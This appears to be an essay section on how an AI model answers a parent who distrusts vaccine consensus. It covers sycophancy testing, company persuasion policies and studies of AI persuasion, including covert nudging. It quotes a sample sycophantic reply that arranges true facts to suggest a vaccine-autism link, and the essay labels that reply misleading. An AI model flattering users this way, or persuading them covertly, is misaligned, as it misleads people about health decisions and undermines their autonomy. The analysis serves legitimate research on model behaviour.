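An assistant may reasonably start with who paid for the studies when answering the suspicious parent, and with how the researchers designed them when answering the paediatrician. Both answers should contain the same facts and support the same conclusion. This applies only to general questions, because a user's circumstances should sometimes change the answer. For example, a parent whose child has a weakened immune system needs different advice about which vaccines are safe.

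Models word their answers differently each time, so a single answer per identity would prove little. The developer should ask repeatedly under each identity and check whether answers differ more between identities than within one. If the assistant's stated confidence varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a 1-point shift between two identities would take about 140 answers for each. Vaccines are also a fairly easy test because the evidence is strong. Sycophancy may appear more readily on questions such as the origin of COVID-19, where an assistant can drift towards the user's view without saying anything plainly false.

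The test should also include conversations in which the model has to infer the user's distrust from context. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. A model might respond carefully to "I distrust the CDC" because it looks like a test, but respond differently to a parent who has spent ten messages complaining about the agency. A second round, in which each user objects without offering new evidence, would identify assistants that answer well at first but then give in.

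Tone is the hardest part to score. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses a model to sort answers by tone into categories such as "neutral professional" and "over-simplified patronizing". The patronising category includes phrases such as "This is very easy, you just need to". Automatic scoring makes thousands of comparisons practical, but the scoring model may apply the same standard of politeness as the assistant. Distrustful users and people who left school early should therefore rate a sample of the answers, without knowing which identity each was written for.

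An assistant could still pass the test by giving every user the same poor answer. If it told them only that health agencies agree, its verdict, confidence and tone would stay fixed, but the parent would learn no more than before. The developer therefore also needs a list, agreed in advance, of the facts any good answer should contain.

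## Composing a reply for a user who sees the consensus as propaganda

Even when an assistant gives a distrustful parent accurate evidence, its reply may be designed to achieve something the parent never asked for, such as getting a child vaccinated. In most of the conspiracy experiments, the AIs were instructed to change people's minds. Companies are warier of letting their assistants try to change users' minds, so a developer has to decide the purpose of a reply before its content.

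### Whether an assistant may try to persuade

The Model Spec that OpenAI introduced in May 2024 listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default behaviour. In one example, the model tells a user that the Earth is round, the user insists that it is flat, and the model replies that it isn't there to persuade them. That reply is polite, but it would give the parent nothing to think about.

OpenAI later replaced this default with a rule about agendas. In its summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI asks its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to help people make their own decisions. Hiding relevant facts counts as steering. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* also quotes a clause under which refusing to discuss a topic is "itself a form of agenda". By that standard, Gemini's stock refusals to people curious about conspiracy theories took sides.

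Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model may tell a user that a theory lacks evidence but shouldn't set out to change the user's mind. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz found that promise unchanged in the October 2026 revision. Objectivity is still a strong default in the spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a one-sided case, but the model shouldn't assume that they want one, for example by giving the case against vaccines to a parent who has only complained about the CDC.

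Anthropic gives its models more room to argue. Askell and colleagues let Claude try to change people's beliefs with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and with appeals to emotion or self-interest if these are accurate and relevant, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. They also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. They consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude tries to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover.

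Both companies would let an assistant tell the parent that vaccines do not cause autism and explain why. They seem to differ over what the assistant should do if the parent answers, "I still don't believe it." OpenAI's model would probably leave the matter there unless the parent wanted to continue, while Claude could offer another argument.

The case for restraint has become stronger as models have improved. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world-championship debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the humans had researched the issue in advance and stood to win £1,000. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

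Using only facts may not keep persuasion honest. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A parent who receives twenty true statements in a minute can't inspect many of them. A model might also be wrong: in mid-2021, an assistant instructed to change minds about ivermectin could have argued ably for a drug that didn't work against COVID-19.

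The public doesn't clearly favour either approach. When OpenAI compared its rules with the views of members of the public, the two matched about 80% of the time. Critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories were among the few subjects where they differed.

The case for persuasion begins with the parent having asked, and with the risk that a child who misses the MMR vaccine can catch measles. A friend with medical training would probably argue a little. Also, telling a model not to persuade doesn't stop it from influencing people. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes voice conversations that shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade.

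How much persuasive power an assistant loses by only informing people probably depends on the question. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that an AI told only to inform reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as one told to persuade. But on political questions, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that informational answers had no detectable effect, while explicitly telling the model to argue a side had a large and statistically significant one. Political questions often depend on values, which information alone doesn't settle. Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question, so an assistant that only presents the evidence may lose very little persuasive power.

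### Covert and open persuasion

A company could try to avoid the argument by having its assistant nudge users' views without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and a third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

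The single open conversation moved attitudes more than ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the conversation made a difference of 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert persuasion.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. For the same reason, the conspiracy experiments are limited evidence about ordinary users. But the parent has raised the subject, so their conversation is more like the open one.

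The experiment doesn't show that honesty about the aim made the open conversation more effective, because a concentrated argument differs from a few remarks spread over two months in many ways besides disclosure. It does suggest that a company would gain little from stealth. The risk would be large, because a parent who found out that an assistant had been secretly trying to change their mind would be right to suspect capture more strongly and to doubt its answers on other subjects too.

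Being open also has a drawback. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports one penalty for trying to persuade and another for using AI, based on people in the US and UK who imagined a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about a political issue. An assistant answering a question isn't canvassing, but it could start to feel that way if it kept arguing after the parent had lost interest.

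A reasonable aim is therefore to give the parent an accurate answer and the reasons for it, and to argue further only if the parent engages. The assistant succeeds if the parent understands the evidence better. That would hold even if the parent still declined the vaccine, though the refusal would be disappointing for public health.

### Three replies to the same parent

Suppose the parent writes, "Do vaccines cause autism? Drug companies pay the health agencies, so I don't believe the official line." An assistant that relies on authority might reply:

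> No, the World Health Organization and the American Academy of Pediatrics agree that vaccines do not cause autism. Claims that they do are misinformation. Vaccines go through clinical trials before approval, and health authorities continue to monitor their safety. I recommend speaking to a healthcare professional about your child's vaccinations.

Everything in this reply is true, and it would satisfy a parent who trusts those organisations, but this parent has just explained why they don't. The reply doesn't address that explanation, gives the parent nothing to check, and describes their worry as misinformation.

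A sycophantic assistant might reply:

An assistant can win a distrustful user's approval with a misleading reply. Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the assistant answers, "Drug companies pay for a lot of medical research, and even the CDC now says studies 'have not ruled out' a link. Many parents have noticed changes in their children soon after a vaccination. Nobody can promise that a vaccine is completely safe, so trust your instincts." The factual claims are true, but the reply omits the evidence a parent needs to interpret them. Large studies in several countries, some of them publicly funded, have found no link between autism and the vaccines they examined. No study can rule out a link with complete certainty, and signs of autism often become noticeable around the age when children get routine vaccines. A better reply would acknowledge the industry funding and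 then explain this evidence.

A fact-checker would find little to correct in this reply. Companies do fund research, the CDC does say this, and parents do report such changes. But the reply misleads by leaving out every study that looked for a link and treating the absence of a guarantee as a reason for alarm.

A reply that leads with evidence takes more work:

> Vaccines almost certainly don't cause autism. I'm most confident about the MMR vaccine, because researchers have studied it far more than the others. You have a point about money, since industry fees cover nearly half the budget of the FDA, which approves vaccines in the US. So here's some evidence from Denmark, where researchers followed 657,461 children. Doctors diagnosed autism 7% less often in those who'd had the MMR vaccine, and the real difference could plausibly be anything from 15% less to 2% more. A foundation that controls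 a drug company paid for part of the study, but that company doesn't make MMR vaccines. Scientists took the idea of a link seriously after a small 1998 study, which turned out to be fraudulent, and came to agree because teams in several countries then looked for a link and didn't find one. The CDC's website now says studies haven't ruled a link out. No study can rule out a tiny effect, but a large one would very probably have shown up by now. Officials have made real mistakes with vaccines. Japan used a version of MMR for four years before withdrawing it in 1993 because it could cause meningitis, though autism diagnoses in Yokohama kept rising afterwards. Today's MMR vaccines can also cause a seizure with fever in somewhere between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 600 children, usually without lasting harm. I'd change my answer if several large, careful studies found clearly more autism in vaccinated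 children than in similar unvaccinated ones. What you do is your decision. Was there a particular vaccine or child that made you wonder?

In a real conversation, the assistant should link to each study.

The figures come from primary research. The Danish study, published by Hviid and colleagues in 2019, compared vaccinated children with 31,619 who had not received the MMR vaccine. The researchers also looked at children whose older siblings had autism, and checked whether diagnoses clustered after vaccination. They found no increased risk in either case. The second check matters to anyone who knows a child who seemed to change soon after an injection.

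Hideo Honda and colleagues published the Yokohama study in 2005. In the part of the city they examined, MMR vaccination fell to zero among children born from 1993 onwards, but autism diagnoses continued to rise. If the combined vaccine had been a major cause, diagnoses should have fallen, or at least levelled off. This is weaker evidence than the Danish study, because growing awareness of autism could have hidden a small fall. Japanese children still received separate measles and rubella vaccines, so the study provides little evidence about those.

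The range for seizures comes from two studies with different results. Mogens Vestergaard and colleagues found about 1.6 extra cases per 1,000 Danish children in the two weeks after vaccination, and no increase in epilepsy later. An American team led by William Barlow had estimated 0.25 to 0.34 extra cases per 1,000. Giving only the American figure would have made the vaccine look safer, and a parent who later found the Danish one might wonder why the assistant had left it out.

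### How well the evidence supports each part

In the table, "tested with AI" means that participants in an experiment received messages from an AI or from something they believed was one. "Tested only with people" means that the messages came from a person or an institution.

| Part of the reply | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | Tested with AI | Only people and institutions have tested numerical ranges |
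| Answer to the user's own reason | Tested with AI | Results on vaccines are mixed |
| Checkable evidence | Tested with AI | Few participants can have checked anything |
| How experts came to agree | Tested only with people | It helped on one subject and perhaps not on another |
| Real institutional failures | Tested only with people, indirectly | Experiments disclosed a vaccine's drawbacks, not an agency's past |
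| What would change the verdict | Untested | It might invite more argument |
| Decision left to the user | Tested only with people | It may lower vaccination |

No experiment has tested all seven together, or measured whether distrustful users come back after receiving such a reply.

The second and third parts have the best support, because evidence that addressed people's own claims accounted for most of the persuasion in the conspiracy dialogues. Those experiments can't show whether it matters that users can check the evidence. The capture model predicts that it does, but a fluent, specific falsehood might have persuaded participants just as well.

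In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range reduced trust less than a verbal warning of uncertainty did. The sample reply therefore gives "15% less to 2% more" instead of mentioning "some uncertainty".

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, because some of the AI's answers were wrong. Hedging therefore helps when an assistant may well be mistaken. On the MMR vaccine, it would mostly lead people to reject a correct answer, so the reply should express doubt only about the vaccines with less direct evidence.

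Explaining how scientists reached agreement may make the agreement more convincing. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2021) taught Americans with false beliefs why scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise it, then showed them a news article reporting a consensus. For genetically engineered food, this corrected more false beliefs than the article alone, but it didn't clearly work for climate change. The lesson was about consensus in general, whereas the sample reply explains a particular consensus. A parent who suspects bribery may need to hear who the researchers were and who paid them.

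It is mostly a guess that promising to change the answer if new evidence appears will help. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives one reason to include the promise. In its experiments, people discussed matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise. All of them received replies from a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

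For most users, then, a fixed position may make an assistant more persuasive. But the parent already suspects the assistant of never changing its answer, and a fixed position could confirm that suspicion. By naming the evidence that would change its verdict, the assistant shows the parent that its answer can change. This may also encourage the parent to argue back, which could make the assistant less persuasive but would give it real objections to answer. A captured assistant could make the same promise, so the promise is more credible if the parent can see that the assistant has already changed an answer when the facts changed.

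### When the assistant has made a mistake

An assistant without web search might tell the parent that the CDC finds no link between vaccines and autism, but that description of the agency's position has been out of date since November 2025. If the parent points to the CDC's current page, the assistant has to correct what it said about the agency without abandoning its conclusion about vaccines.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of recovery. In it, 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which at one point made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew later corrected the claim for some participants, while others got the correction from a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

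All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.8 when either of the others corrected it (d of about 0.6). Several participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty.

The experiment had no group in which the mistake went uncorrected, so it can't show whether Drew would have kept more trust by saying nothing, but that is a poor reason to leave an error uncorrected. The participants had also just had several minutes of pleasant small talk with Drew and had no reason to think it was lying. Sen and Lee cite research that separates failures of competence from failures of integrity, and finding and fixing an error mainly repairs the first kind. The parent may see an outdated claim about the CDC as a failure of integrity. The assistant should say exactly what it got wrong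 and why: "I said the CDC finds no link. That was its position until November 2025, and I should have checked. The studies themselves haven't changed."

### When candour lowers acceptance

Disclosing unfavourable facts about a vaccine can make people less willing to take it even while raising their trust in the health authorities, as it did in the COVID-19 experiments by Petersen and colleagues. Some of that effect is appropriate, since people have learned that the vaccine has drawbacks. The reluctance might be smaller for the MMR vaccine, whose common side effects are mild and whose benefits are large. The authorities in those experiments, though, were admitting something against their own interests. An assistant that describes Japan's meningitis cases is admitting someone else's mistake, so it should gain less trust, except from a parent who thinks it works for the vaccine makers.

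John Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. British participants who began with negative or neutral views consistently found the balanced messages more trustworthy. The two kinds of message led to similar intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. On nuclear power, the persuasive message won more support even though people trusted it less, so a company that measured only support would have picked the less trusted message.

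The reply also needs to explain what it admits. In a 1999 review of research on one-sided and two-sided messages, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised opposing arguments and answered them were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left the arguments unanswered were less persuasive. The sample reply therefore concedes that industry fees fund the FDA and then turns to evidence from Denmark. Stopping at the concession would have left the parent with a better argument against vaccines.

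Even a successful correction may not lead to vaccination. In an experiment published in 2014, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues gave some of 1,759 American parents a text, based on CDC material, that refuted the link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Belief in the link fell. But among the parents who were least favourable to vaccines, the share who said they were very likely to vaccinate a future child dropped from 70% to 45%. Perhaps these parents defended their decision by thinking of other objections. This was only one subgroup in one experiment, and later research has rarely found such reversals, so the assistant should still present the evidence. But it should also ask what else worries the parent, because autism may not be the only obstacle.

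Leaving the decision to the parent could lower vaccination too. Douglas Opel and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings of 111 conversations about vaccines between American clinicians and parents. When the clinician opened with something like "Well, we have to do some shots", 26% of parents resisted, compared with 83% when the clinician asked what the parent wanted to do. In a follow-up, parents whose clinicians asked were less likely to accept every vaccine but more likely to rate the visit highly. Clinicians chose how to open, however, and may have asked the parents they already knew to be hesitant.

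Other research suggests the opposite. Christopher Carpenter pooled 42 studies in 2013 and found that people were more likely to agree to a request when the person asking added that they were free to refuse. The effect was weaker when people didn't have to act at once, so it may be weaker for vaccination, which usually means booking an appointment. An assistant can't copy the presumptive doctor anyway, because that approach depends on the parent's trust in the doctor and on a nurse being ready to give the vaccine.

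Whether a candid reply is worth persuading fewer users depends partly on how often users return. Suppose a one-sided reply persuades 12 of every 100 distrustful parents and a candid one persuades 10. If candour brings back five more parents, who each ask four more questions, and the assistant corrects a mistaken belief one time in ten, those two corrections make up the difference. If candour brings back only one more parent, the assistant makes an average of 0.4 extra corrections, which is too few. Nobody has measured these numbers. Whatever they turn out to be, a developer that forbids its assistant to hide relevant facts has already ruled out the one-sided reply.
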